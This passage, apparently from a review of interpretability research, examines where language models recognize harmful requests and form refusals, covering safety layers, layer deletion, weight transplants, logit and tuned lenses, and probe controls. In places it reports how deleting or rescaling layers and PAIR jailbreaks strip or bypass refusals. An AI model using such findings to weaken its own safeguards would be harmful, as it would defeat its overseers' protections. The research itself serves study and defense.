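The search also suggests that something relevant happens before the gap appears. For Llama-2-7B, it started at layer 9, where the researchers had placed the beginning of the gap, and added layers 6, 7 and 8. Scaling these three as well raised the count from 237 to 297. The final range also starts earlier than the initial one in Llama-3-8B (layer 6 instead of 7) and Gemma-2B (layer 6 instead of 8). Only Phi-3-mini's starting layer stayed the same.

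Li and colleagues applied these ranges by freezing the safety layers while further training the models on harmless data. This limited the average rise in harmful replies to 3.5 percentage points, compared with 25.5 when they updated all the layers.

### How much the scaling results show

Unlike similarity curves, weight scaling shows how changing the model affects its replies. Without scaling, Phi-3-mini refused 270 of the 721 harmless requests. Scaling layers 11 to 15 by 0.8 reduced the number to 149, and scaling them by 1.2 raised it to 368. Of the ranges tested, layers 11 to 15 had the largest effect in both directions.

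A 32-layer model has 528 possible ranges of consecutive layers. The Llama-2-7B search tested only ten, all close to the initial estimate. It set the end at layer 14 while the start was fixed at layer 9, then moved the start to layer 6 without testing other ends again. The search could therefore have missed a range far from the initial estimate, or two separate groups of layers, with a larger effect.

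The ranges also differ in length. Scaling layers 6 to 14 changes nine layers, while scaling layers 9 to 14 changes six, so the larger effect may partly reflect a larger disturbance. Length can't be the whole explanation, because adding layer 5 to the Llama-2-7B range cut the number of refusals from 297 to 189. Li and colleagues attribute such drops to amplifying layers that have little to do with safety, which dilutes the effect of those that do. But amplifying layer 5 might also disrupt the model's general processing of language, which later layers need to recognize an alarming request. Comparing ranges of equal length at different depths would remove the effect of length but would not decide between these two explanations.

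The disturbance can be considerable. If α multiplies every weight matrix in a layer, the information that attention copies from other tokens passes through two scaled matrices, so a factor of 1.2 becomes 1.44. At α = 1.5, Llama-3-8B answered "How to kill time?" with repeated sentences about trying to make a smile. At 1.05, the number of refusals hardly depended on which layers the researchers scaled. They chose α by moving away from 1 in steps of 0.05 until the refusal counts for different ranges of layers clearly differed.

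Counting mistaken refusals is an indirect way to find where a model recognizes malice. The researchers can tell whether the model is refusing from the first four to eight tokens of each reply. More refusals could mean that the scaled layers detect danger, that they turn an earlier detection into a refusal, or that they change the input to later layers that do either. The ranges are therefore better evidence of where changing the weights affects refusal than of where refusal first becomes readable.

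### Removing layers

In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) also looked for "safety layers", but by removing layers from the model. They deleted one or more consecutive layers, gave the model a harmful request and recorded the deleted layers as candidates if the model now produced a harmful reply. After going through the harmful requests, they chose the layers they had recorded most often.

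This method puts the critical layers earlier. In Llama-2-7B they are layers 4 to 6 of 32, counted from 0, or 16–22% of the depth. In Mistral-7B, which also has 32 layers, they are layers 2 to 6 (9–22%). Li and colleagues write that the Llama-2 range differs entirely from their own, but both ranges include layer 6.

Zhao, Li and colleagues also measured how similar different kinds of prompt were at each layer. They made small changes to 50 jailbreak prompts to produce ordinary harmful prompts and benign ones. Similarity between the types was high from layer 0 to layer 10, and benign and harmful prompts were clearly different only from layer 11 onwards. The layers they found to be critical in their deletion test are therefore all in the range where the similarity curve shows little difference.

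Deleting layers has its own problems. The researchers acknowledge that early layers are also important for understanding the request. A model without them may therefore fail to refuse because it no longer understands what the user wants. Deletion also gives the later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. The search starts at layer 1 and stops when the model gives a harmful reply, so it may record early layers more often partly because it tries them first.

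In a further experiment, which does not depend on the order of the search, the researchers edited a single layer of Mistral-7B to make the model more likely to refuse. They then attacked it with PAIR, which uses another language model to write jailbreaks. Without editing, 85.0% of the attacks succeeded. The success rate was 12.3% after they edited layer 4, 19.0% after layer 13, and 78.4% after layer 26. Layer 13 is well outside the range that the deletion test found for Mistral-7B, yet editing it worked almost as well as editing layer 4. This supports a difference between late layers and the rest, but not a narrow set of safety layers near the start.

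### Attempts to find the same layers again

If safety layers are a fixed part of a model, researchers should find the same ones with different sets of harmful requests. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), a separate group from the one that proposed safety layers, tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, using the original code and the same four models.

In the first stage, similarity curves across ten datasets supported the existence of a consistent range of layers in which harmful and harmless requests move apart. In the second stage, the researchers could not reproduce the over-refusal results using a judge based on GPT-4, and they could not identify a unique set of layers across three datasets. The different way of judging refusals may partly explain the failure, but the exact limits, such as layers 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7B, have much weaker support than the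 general shape of the curve.

The same paper tested three methods for finding smaller safety-related parts of a model, such as individual weights or neurons. It measured agreement as the number of parts identified with all ten datasets divided by the number identified with at least one, so a value of 1 means perfect agreement. For neurons in Llama-2-7B, the value was 0.62, and it fell to 0.16 after the researchers removed neurons that were also important for ordinary requests. Low agreement is therefore not limited to whole layers. Li, Su and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that safety depends on different parts of the model for different inputs, or that a safety region exists but has no precise boundary. The second would fit the layer results well, since the rough range of layers is similar across datasets but its edges differ.

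### Moving weights into a model that does not refuse

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) studied two pairs of models, a Qwen pair with 28 layers and a Llama pair with 32. The models in each pair have the same architecture, but only one has had safety training. The researchers copied some of the safety-trained model's weights into the other model. If the resulting hybrid refuses harmful requests more often, the copied weights must contribute to refusal. They kept only prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered.

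Feed-forward weights had a much larger effect than attention weights. In a follow-up test on the Qwen pair with 100 harmful requests, copying all the feed-forward weights produced 61 refusals, while copying all the attention weights produced 8.

To find out which depths mattered, Zong and colleagues divided the feed-forward weights into blocks of four layers. They first copied the block that added the most refusals, then the best of the remaining blocks, and so on. In all six combinations of model pair and dataset, they copied layers 8 to 11 first, counting from 0. These layers are 32–43% of the way through the 28-layer models and 28–38% of the way through the 32-layer ones, and they fall within Li and colleagues' range for Llama-3-8B.

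The six-out-of-six agreement is weaker than it looks. Each original dataset contained only 30 harmful requests, and in two of the six searches layers 8 to 11 tied with other blocks on refusals. In one of those two, no single block produced any refusals, so the researchers chose between blocks by counting other safe replies. In the follow-up test, layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals out of 100, but layers 20 to 23 produced 11. Copying both attention and feed-forward weights for five consecutive layers gave 8 refusals at the start, middle or end of the model.

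The two pairs also differ in which half of the network affects refusal more. In the Llama pair, copying the first half of the layers produced 18, 2 and 10 refusals on the three datasets, while copying the second half produced 0, 2 and 0. This is consistent with an experiment by Li and colleagues, who copied the second half of the chat version of Llama-3-8B into its base version and got better-written answers but no refusals. In the follow-up test on the Qwen pair, however, copying the second half produced 44 refusals, compared with 24 for the first half.

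The effects of separate blocks are also not additive. With six of the seven feed-forward blocks copied, the Qwen hybrid refused 64 of the 100 harmful requests, but copying the seventh reduced the number to 61. On one dataset, the Llama hybrid went from 8 refusals with six blocks to 4 with seven. A block's effect depends on which others are already in place, so a block that does little on its own may still be important in the complete model.

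## Reading intermediate layers as words

The logit lens shows which words a layer's activations favour, whereas probes and similarity curves show only that activations differ between requests. It needs no labelled prompts, because it takes the parts of the model that choose the next token after the last layer and applies them to earlier layers. Refusal words usually become prominent in the second half of the network, well after the layers where probes first separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

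### From an activation to a word

A researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. In GPT-2, an early language model, its predictions move fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer, according to Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. The formula is:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here h is the residual-stream vector at the chosen layer and position. The function norm is the normalization the model applies after its last layer. In many recent models it divides the vector by its root mean square, a measure of the typical size of its entries, and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. W_U is the output matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. *LLM Microscope* (2025) gives the formula without the normalization, but leaving it out can change which token scores highest,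 because the learned weights enlarge some entries and shrink others.

Imagine a miniature model whose activations have three entries, whose learned weights are all 1, and whose vocabulary is "I", "Sure" and "The". The rows of its output matrix are (2, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 0). Suppose that after some layer the activation for the heroin request is (2, 2, 2). The calculation has three steps:

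1. The root mean square is 2, so normalization gives (1, 1, 1).
2. Multiplying by each row gives scores of 2 for "I", 2 for "Sure" and 3 for "The".
3. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 21%, 21% and 58%.

At this layer, the lens gives "The" as the most likely next word, but the model may write something else. In *PatchLens*, a study of teaching tools, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe a workshop participant who gave a model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer's top word was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Lincroft and colleagues also warn that the model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked word.

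### Turning words into a refusal score

The lens produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so researchers have to reduce its output to a score for refusal. One option is the rank of a word such as "sorry", where rank 1 is the most probable token. Another is the probability of a word that typically begins a refusal, such as "I".

A third option is to score the gap between refusal words and compliance words, as *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) does with two word lists. Its refusal list has 26 entries, including "I can't", "Sorry", "policy" and "illegal". The method splits phrases into tokens and ignores their order, so the "help" in "I can't help" counts towards refusal even though a willing reply may also contain it. Words such as "illegal" and "dangerous" could raise the score because of a request's topic. According to the paper, its results remain stable when the lists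 change.

### Positive and negative words in Llama 2

In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens at the final prompt position of Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers. The first few layers gave meaningless tokens. Around layers 16 to 24, counted from 0 (53–78% of the depth), the top-ranked tokens were positive words for normal requests and negative words for malicious ones. In later layers, the opening words of the reply replaced them.

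The researchers call the middle-layer words "emotion" guesses. They found no such pattern in the base version of the model, where different requests led to the same neutral tokens, such as "answer". With jailbreak prompts, the words in the chat model's middle layers were ambiguous. This suggests that the words partly reflect the coming reply, but a negative word could also describe the request itself. The leading tokens are stronger evidence of a coming refusal once they are the ones the model usually uses to begin a refusal.

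To measure how similar the words are across prompts, Zhou and colleagues defined *top-K intermediate consistency*. They take the k highest-scoring tokens for each of N prompts at a given layer and find the k tokens that appear in the most lists. The consistency is the average share of prompts whose lists contain these tokens:

consistency = (1/k) × sum over the k most common tokens of (number of lists containing the token / N)

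For example, suppose k is 2 and four prompts give these lists:

- "sorry", "unfortunately"
- "sorry", "unfortunately"
- "sorry", "cannot"
- "danger", "cannot"

"Sorry" appears in three of the four lists and "unfortunately" in two, so the consistency is (3/4 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.625. "Cannot" also appears in two lists, so using it instead of "unfortunately" gives the same result. The measure does not take into account what the words mean, so the consistency would be 1 if every prompt led to the same k meaningless tokens.

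Zhou and colleagues calculated the measure with k = 5 for malicious requests and averaged it over eight middle layers. They compared each model's average with how often it complied with harmful requests. The correlation was −0.516 for plain malicious requests and −0.810 for jailbreaks, so models with more consistent words tended to comply less often.

These correlations come from only seven models. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from −0.91 to 0.39 for the first and from −0.97 to −0.15 for the second, so the first is compatible with no relationship. The published table also seems to have shifted columns for one of the two Mistral models, because the value printed as its compliance rate equals the average of its consistency values. Correcting the columns gives correlations of −0.46 and −0.80, close to the published ones.

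Most of the stronger correlation comes from a difference between model families. Jailbreaks succeeded less than 5% of the time against the three Llama chat models, and between 48% and 73% against the two Vicuna and two Mistral models. Among those four, the models with higher consistency were not harder to jailbreak. The Llama models may differ from the others in many ways besides their middle-layer words.

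### When "sorry" becomes the leading word

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) used 17 saved refusals of harmful requests, all beginning "I'm sorry, but I". They tracked the rank of two words in each refusal through the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: "sorry" and the word that begins the refusal itself ("cannot", the "can" of "can't" or the "don" of "don't").

| Block (counted from 0) | "Sorry" ranked first | "Cannot", "can" or "don" ranked first |
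|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| 22 | 14 of 17 | 10 of 17 |
| 27 (last) | 17 of 17 | 15 of 17 |

In every refusal, "Sorry" first reached the top rank at block 22 or 23, which are 82% and 86% of the way through the network.

The researchers took these readings at positions in the reply rather than at the last prompt token. "Sorry" is the third token of the reply, so the model had already produced "I'm" before predicting it. The result therefore identifies the layer at which "sorry" becomes the top prediction in a reply that has already begun. The sample also contains no answered requests, so it can't be used to measure how well the rank of "sorry" separates refusals from other replies. Howard and colleagues say that their result does not identify the point at which a refusal decision takes effect.

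Howard and colleagues contrast this with a linear classifier that reads the final prompt position and predicts whether the model will refuse when it always picks the most probable token. The classifier's AUC is between 0.992 and 0.996 in seven models, and they conclude that the refusal precedes its wording. The refusal does come first in token position, since the classifier works before the model has written anything, but this doesn't show that the classifier needs fewer layers. For Qwen2.5-7B, they compared all the layers and chose layer 22, about the depth where "sorry" first ranks highest.

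### Why the words appear later than a probe's signal

A trained probe can use any direction in the activations, while the logit lens detects only directions that affect word scores. In the miniature model, suppose the activation is (2, 2, −2) for the yoga request and (2, 2, 2) for the heroin request. The third entry in all three rows of the output matrix is zero, so the lens gives both requests the same probabilities, but a probe that reads the third entry of the activation can distinguish them.

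Suppose the next layer adds 4 to the first entry whenever the third is positive. The activation for the heroin request becomes (6, 2, 2), and the probability of "I" rises from 21% to 64%. The probe could separate the requests one layer before the refusal word became the most probable.

The gap score makes the connection between the two methods exact. For the words "Sorry" and "Sure", it is:

gap = (row for "Sorry" − row for "Sure") · norm(h)

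Dividing h by its root mean square does not change the sign of the gap. A rule that predicts refusal whenever the gap is positive is therefore a linear probe, with weights that come from the output matrix instead of from probe training. The best possible linear probe at the same layer and position must be at least as accurate, so it can't reach a given accuracy threshold at a later layer than the gap rule does. A probe trained on limited data may still do worse, particularly on unfamiliar prompts, because it can overfit to its training set, while the gap rule has no training set to overfit.

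Requiring a word to reach rank 1 makes the measured onset of refusal even later, because the word must outscore every other token in the vocabulary. "Sorry" could score well above "Sure" for harmful requests, and well below it for harmless ones, many layers before either word ranked near the top.

A delay between the two signals could have at least two explanations. The model may detect a harmful topic early and compute the refusal only later, or it may compute the refusal early but represent it in directions that don't yet affect word scores. The logit lens alone can't show which is true.

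### Unreliable early layers and the tuned lens

During training, the final normalization and the output matrix receive activations only from the last layer. Earlier layers may represent the same information in other directions or at another scale, so their lens readings can be meaningless. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent dominate the lens's top predictions in early layers, and attributes this to the lens failing to decode those layers. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens also favours some tokens regardless of the input until the very end of the network. The absence of refusal words at layer 5 is therefore weak evidence that the model has not yet represented a refusal.

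Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a remedy. It adds a trained translation step for each layer:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(A · h + b))

Researchers fit the matrix A and the vector b so that the predictions at that layer match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. In a 560-million-parameter version of the language model BLOOM, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens, so its predictions fitted the text better.

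In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to study refusal at the final prompt position. They gave two models questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, sampled eight or ten replies to each question and grouped the questions by how often the model refused. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the usual first word of a refusal began to rise around layer 11, and it rose more for questions the model refused most of the time than for questions it never refused. Every question came from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, so a contrast between hazardous and everyday topics can't explain the difference, though the refused questions may still have been more alarming.

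When given the questions as multiple choice and asked for only a letter, the models almost never refused, and the probability of the refusal word stayed near zero at every layer. The probability of the correct letter rose sharply over a few layers (15 to 18 in Llama-3.1-8B).

| Study | Model | Method and position | What appears | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat (32 layers) | Logit lens, final prompt position | Positive or negative words | 16–24, from 0 | 53–78% |
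| Epifantsev and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Tuned lens, final prompt position | Gradual rise of "I" | 11–25, from 1 | 34–78% |
| Epifantsev and colleagues | Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | Tuned lens, final prompt position | Gradual rise of "I" or "As" | 16–35, from 1 | 44–97% |
| Howard and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | Logit lens, inside the reply | "Sorry" reaches rank 1 | 22–23, from 0 | 82–86% |

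The earlier start with the tuned lens has two possible causes besides the difference in models. First, the start of a gradual rise comes before the layer at which a word reaches rank 1. Second, the translation step may perform some of the computation that later layers normally perform. In the miniature model, a translator could learn to add the third entry of the activation to the first, because this helps it match the final prediction. The activation for the heroin request would change from (2, 2, 2) to (4, 2, 2), which gives "I" the highest score. The tuned lens would then show "I" in the lead a layer before the logit lens did. If the third entry recorded only that the request was harmful, the tuned lens would have produced a refusal word from information about the topic alone. An early signal from the tuned lens, like one from a probe, may therefore reflect recognition of the topic rather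 than refusal.

Evidence on how well the tuned lens works is mixed. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports checks in which the lens's early predictions reflected information in the activations rather than a bias from training. *LatentLens* (2026) tested the tuned lens on a language model's activations for parts of an image. In one model, the tuned lens made more of the readings from early layers interpretable, but it reduced the share of interpretable readings in layers 24 to 31 by 31 to 44 percentage points.

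### How much depends on the chosen words

A refusal score can only detect refusals that begin with the chosen words. "I" works well in Epifantsev and colleagues' data for Llama-3.1-8B, where 99.5% of refusals and 1.7% of other replies begin with it. But the prompts in that data were factual questions, and most answers began with words like "The" or "To". In everyday conversation, willing replies may begin with "I" more often, as in "I'd be happy to help".

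A longer phrase is more specific but misses more refusals. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measures refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by the log-probability that the reply starts with "I can't". The phrase accounts for about 88% of refusals, and the score has an AUC of 0.764 on a balanced set of prompts. Although the score uses the model's output after the last layer, it still ranks many refused prompts below answered ones.

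The words that signal a refusal also depend on the model and its reason for refusing. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied how Qwen3-1.7B declines questions about events after its training data ends. He trained a probe to separate refusals from wrong answers, then put the direction it learned at the last layer through the output matrix. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", which matches the model's usual opening, "As of my knowledge cutoff". A score based on "sorry" would have missed these refusals. Opening with such words does not guarantee a refusal. Kazei altered the activations behind a set of wrong answers so that nearly all of the replies opened this way, but only about 30% became refusals.

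In models that write out their reasoning before they answer, the first word may be a poor predictor of refusal. *First Token Matters* (2026) finds that words such as "Okay" come to dominate the deep layers of these models whether or not they eventually refuse.

### Features of refusal language in Gemma 2

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for refusal language without relying on a list of opening words. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a small number of active "features" from a dictionary of thousands. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, which has 42 layers, they examined the features most associated with harmful rather than neutral requests.

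At layer 9 (21–24% of the depth, depending on whether counting starts at 1 or 0), these features mostly concerned procedures, such as step-by-step guides, do-it-yourself projects and chemical reactions. At layer 31 (74–76%), they concerned the language of refusal, including apologies, expressions of regret and safety warnings. This fits the lens results, in which refusal words become prominent late in the network.

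The features at layer 9 may reflect the kind of question more than its harmfulness. The harmful prompts mostly asked for instructions, such as how to counterfeit money at home, while the neutral ones were questions like "What is the speed of light?" A set of harmless requests for instructions would have tested this. Khindkar and Povarova used only ten prompts of each kind to find the features and examined only layers 9, 20 and 31. At layer 20, some of the leading features related to harm and others to subjects such as biology and programming. Features for refusal language could therefore have become prominent at any layer between 20 and 31.

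## What the earliest layers can reveal: wording, topic or decision

Refusal words usually become prominent only in the second half of a network, yet Collu and colleagues' probes classify about 89% of prompts correctly after a single layer. The activations at that layer may reflect the wording of a request, such as the word "heroin". They may represent its topic, including its harmfulness, regardless of phrasing. Or they may already contain the model's decision to refuse. In most datasets, harmful requests differ from harmless ones in all three respects, so a high probe score does not show which one the probe detects.

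### From chance to 85% in one layer

In the paper that introduced the "emotion" guesses, Zhou and colleagues trained probes on ten chat models to sort prompts into normal requests, malicious requests and jailbreaks. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal requests, and the malicious ones came from three public datasets. At each layer, they trained two probes, a linear classifier and a neural network with 100 hidden units, on activations from the final prompt position. They count layers from 0, so "layer 0" below means the activation after the first layer.

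| Model | Classifier | Embedding | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat (32 layers) | Linear | 31.3% | 85.3% | 90.9% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 99.3% |
| | Small network | 32.9% | 97.1% | 97.1% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 (32 layers) | Linear | 31.3% | 39.1% | 62.4% | 88.4% | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| | Small network | 32.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
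| Llama-3-70B (80 layers) | Linear | 31.3% | 72.2% | 76.7% | 82.2% | 90.2% | 97.1% |
| | Small network | 32.9% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.7% |

On the embedding, both classifiers are at chance, which is about 33% for three kinds of prompt. The final token is always the same, so a classifier has to give every prompt the same answer. The linear classifier therefore scores exactly 31.3% in all ten models, which is the share of test prompts that belong to the kind it always chooses.

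After layer 0, the small network scores at least 97.1% in every model, while the linear classifier's scores range from 31.8% in a later version of Mistral-7B to 98.2% in Falcon-7B. The linear classifier may score low in some models because their first layer holds the information in a form that a linear classifier can't use.

Another possible explanation is that the linear classifier, a support vector machine with default settings, was badly tuned. Those settings penalize large weights, which the classifier needs to tell prompts apart if a layer's activations are small. Without this problem, the data should have been easy to fit, since the training set seems to have contained only about 1,050 prompts and each Mistral activation has 4,096 numbers. Rescaling the activations before training, as Kazei does, would help show which explanation is right.

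The labels record each prompt's source, and high accuracy on them is a poor guide to how a model will reply. At layer 5, the linear classifier scores 99.1% in Vicuna-7B and 99.3% in Llama-2-7B-chat, which are trained from the same base model. Yet Vicuna complied with 65% of the jailbreaks and Llama with 5%.

### What one attention step can carry

Between the embedding and the end of layer 0, the final position receives information from the rest of the prompt through a single attention step. Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. One head adds the following to the vector at the final position:

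output = a₁Mx₁ + a₂Mx₂ + … + aₙMxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the vectors for the prompt's tokens, and M is a matrix fixed by training. The weights a₁ to aₙ add up to 1, and each weight depends on how well its token's vector matches a "query" that the head computes from the final position.

In layer 0, an attention head reads the embeddings of separate tokens, so "heroin" has the same vector in every request. The query is also the same in every request because it comes from the final token, which all the requests share. The head therefore adds a weighted average of word vectors. Word order can affect this average only if a token's position affects its weight.

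A linear probe with weights w turns this average into a sum of word scores:

w·output = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ, where s = w·Mx for each token

Suppose "defamatory" and "heroin" each score 6 and every other token scores 0. If the heroin request has 20 equally weighted tokens, its total is (6 + 6) / 20 = 0.6. The yoga request scores 0, so a dividing line at 0.3 separates the two. But a harmless 20-token request to summarize a court ruling on a defamatory article about heroin would also score 0.6.

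The feed-forward step in layer 0 can also respond to combinations of words, such as "kill" together with "person". From layer 1 onwards, attention can draw on vectors that already combine a word with earlier ones. In "How to kill a Python process", for example, the vector for "process" may contain information about "kill" and "Python". A probe after layer 0 can therefore do somewhat more than add up word scores, but word scores alone may be enough to separate the classes in many datasets.

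### How far the wording goes

A text-only baseline shows how well a classifier can do without the model's activations. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used a naive Bayes classifier. It scores each word or short sequence of words by how much more often it appears in malicious training prompts than in harmless ones, then adds up the scores to make a prediction, much as in the formula for the probe. Across pairs of malicious and harmless datasets, its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. Probes on the models' last layers were more than 98% accurate.

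Even a prompt's length can help distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same theme. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that the harmful requests average 86.0 characters and the harmless ones 73.8, and that length alone separates the two sets with an AUC of 0.654.

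If a text-only classifier does as well as a probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the model has represented anything beyond the wording. If the probe does better, the wording features that classifier uses can't explain the whole score, but the advantage may come from the meaning of words rather than from a decision to refuse. A language model tends to give related words similar vectors, so a probe trained on requests about heroin may recognize one about cocaine. A classifier that only counts words can't use the word "cocaine" if it never appeared in the training prompts.

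Matched wording is a stricter control, because it tests whether a probe still works when harmful and harmless prompts are phrased alike. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of malicious requests and keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original malicious requests and on everyday instructions, then tested them on the harmless rewrites. In three models, the probes labelled most of the rewrites malicious and classified only 8% to 37% correctly.

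GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites from two of the datasets to remove the phrasing typical of malicious requests. The probes' accuracy on these harmless prompts rose from 21–37% to 83–100%. The probes also reacted to single words, wrongly flagging 40–80% of XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts.

Wang and colleagues also compared layers. They trained probes on one malicious dataset and one harmless one, then tested them on requests from AdvBench, all of which are malicious.

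| Model | Layer | Accuracy on familiar datasets | Accuracy on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | First | 94.2% | 24.0% |
| | Middle | 99.7% | 38.4% |
| | Last | 99.6% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | First | 97.9% | 23.3% |
| | Middle | 99.6% | 31.7% |
| | Last | 99.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | First | 97.1% | 32.5% |
| | Middle | 99.9% | 46.0% |
| | Last | 99.6% | 43.4% |

The researchers emphasize that probes fail on unfamiliar requests at every depth. But probes on the first layer do worst in all three models, by 8 to 18 percentage points. This fits the idea that early layers mostly give a probe the words themselves, while later layers hold somewhat more information that carries over to other datasets.

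The failures show which patterns these probes used, but the activations may contain others. The training data included no harmless requests phrased like malicious ones, so a probe could make few mistakes by relying on phrasing. A probe trained on matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests might find a different direction. When the researchers asked the three models whether prompts from four datasets were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The models can evidently recognize harm, but this test doesn't show how early they do so, because the answers depend on all the layers and on a prompt that asks for a verdict.

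The style swap in Collu and colleagues' dataset only partly matches the wording, because the harmful requests keep much of their vocabulary. Training a text-only classifier on the same prompts would show how much of the 89% accuracy at the first layer could come from vocabulary.

### Ruling out memorization and irrelevant differences

A probe can also score well for reasons unrelated to harm. The shuffled-label control checks for memorization and for errors such as test prompts leaking into the training set. The researcher assigns the labels at random and retrains the probe. Accuracy on held-out prompts should then fall to chance, because random labels contain no pattern to learn.

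*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) shows why this check has to use held-out prompts. The study concerns political sensitivity rather than harmful requests. It uses 48 prompts, half about subjects politically sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen Square, and half about comparable subjects elsewhere. In all nine models, a linear probe separated the two kinds of training prompt with 100% accuracy at every layer Frank examined.

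In Qwen3-8B, shuffled labels also gave 100% training accuracy from layer 3 onwards. This is expected with 4,096 numbers per activation and only 48 prompts. On held-out prompts, the shuffled labels gave about 50%, while the true labels gave between 73% and 100% across eight models. The held-out results therefore reflect a real difference between the two sets of prompts, though not necessarily one that affects the reply.

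A control task tests whether a probe can learn a random rule, rather than random labels for separate prompts. For example, a researcher might randomly assign each opening verb to a class, so that prompts starting with "Write" belong to class A and those starting with "Explain" belong to class B. A flexible probe can memorize the rule and apply it to new prompts, even though the classes have no meaning. If a probe scores 99% on refusal and 97% on the random rule, most of its success may come from its ability to learn arbitrary links. If it scores 99% on refusal but only 55% on the random rule, that explanation is much weaker.

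Neither control rules out that a probe is detecting a real difference unrelated to harm or refusal. Unrelated topic pairs help check for this by showing how easily a probe separates subjects that should not affect refusal. Frank trained probes to separate food from technology, science from history, and geography from music, with eight prompts per subject. All three reached 100% accuracy at each of the 12 layers he tested in Qwen3-8B. But he measured accuracy on the training prompts, and with so few of them, probes would probably have reached 100% on random labels too.

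Zhou and colleagues provide a better comparison, with held-out prompts. They trained classifiers to tell the 250 normal requests written by GPT-4 from the 250 written by Claude. Averaged across layers, accuracy was between 94% and 97%. All the requests were harmless and covered similar subjects, although Claude's were longer, averaging 13.9 tokens to GPT-4's 9.8. With shuffled labels, accuracy was about 50% in most cases, so memorization can't explain the result. A probe that can tell which company's model wrote a harmless request may also be separating malicious from normal requests partly by who wrote them.

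For three models in the chat format, shuffled labels gave scores of 66% to 67%. The researchers suggest that these models' attention design may be responsible. But some reported scores, such as 61.8%, are impossible with the expected 150 test prompts, so these runs may have used a different dataset with classes of unequal size.

Testing a probe on a held-out category shows whether it has learned something more general than the names of particular subjects. Frank trained probes on five of his six political subjects and tested them on the sixth, so a probe could not succeed on Tiananmen by learning the word "Tiananmen". At the best layer, average accuracy was between 93.8% and 100% in eight models. Because he chose that layer by its test scores, these figures are probably somewhat too high. Accuracy averaged over the middle and later layers was lower, at 78.8% for GLM-4-9B and 83.3% for Phi-4-mini.

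The categories also became readable at different depths. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on Tiananmen and COVID was 100% by layer 3. For Tibet, it was 62.5% at layers 6 to 9 and 87.5% by layer 12. These differences come from very few prompts. Frank lists four prompts for Tibet, but four can't give a score of 62.5%, while eight could. His listed category sizes also add up to 24 prompts instead of 48. If Tibet had eight prompts, the improvement from 62.5% to 87.5% came from two.

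Holding out whole datasets, as Sim and Park did, also tests whether a probe depends on one dataset's style. David and Fomin (2026) did this with 13 benchmarks in *Prompted to Discriminate*, but do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

### The argument from base models

Even a probe that passes all these controls may be detecting harm rather than a coming refusal. Base models can help separate the two because they have not had the later training that teaches chat models to refuse. If early probe accuracy depended on a decision to refuse, it should be much lower in base models.

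Zhou and colleagues found that classifiers separated malicious from normal requests about equally well in base and chat models, with more than 95% accuracy after the first few layers. Wang and colleagues also found little difference between the base and chat versions of three other models. On familiar datasets, probes scored 99.2% in the base version of Gemma-3-4B and 99.6% in the chat version. The scores were 99.6% and 99.5% in Llama-3.1-8B, and 99.6% in both versions of Qwen2.5-14B.

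Separability alone can't show that a chat model has decided to refuse, because the same separability appears in base models, which have no refusal training. Base models may be separating the requests by wording, length or author, so the comparison does not establish Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that models learn ethical concepts during pre-training.

Base models may also decline at times, since their training text may include people turning down requests and perhaps chatbots refusing them. A probe on a base model could then be detecting an actual inclination to decline.

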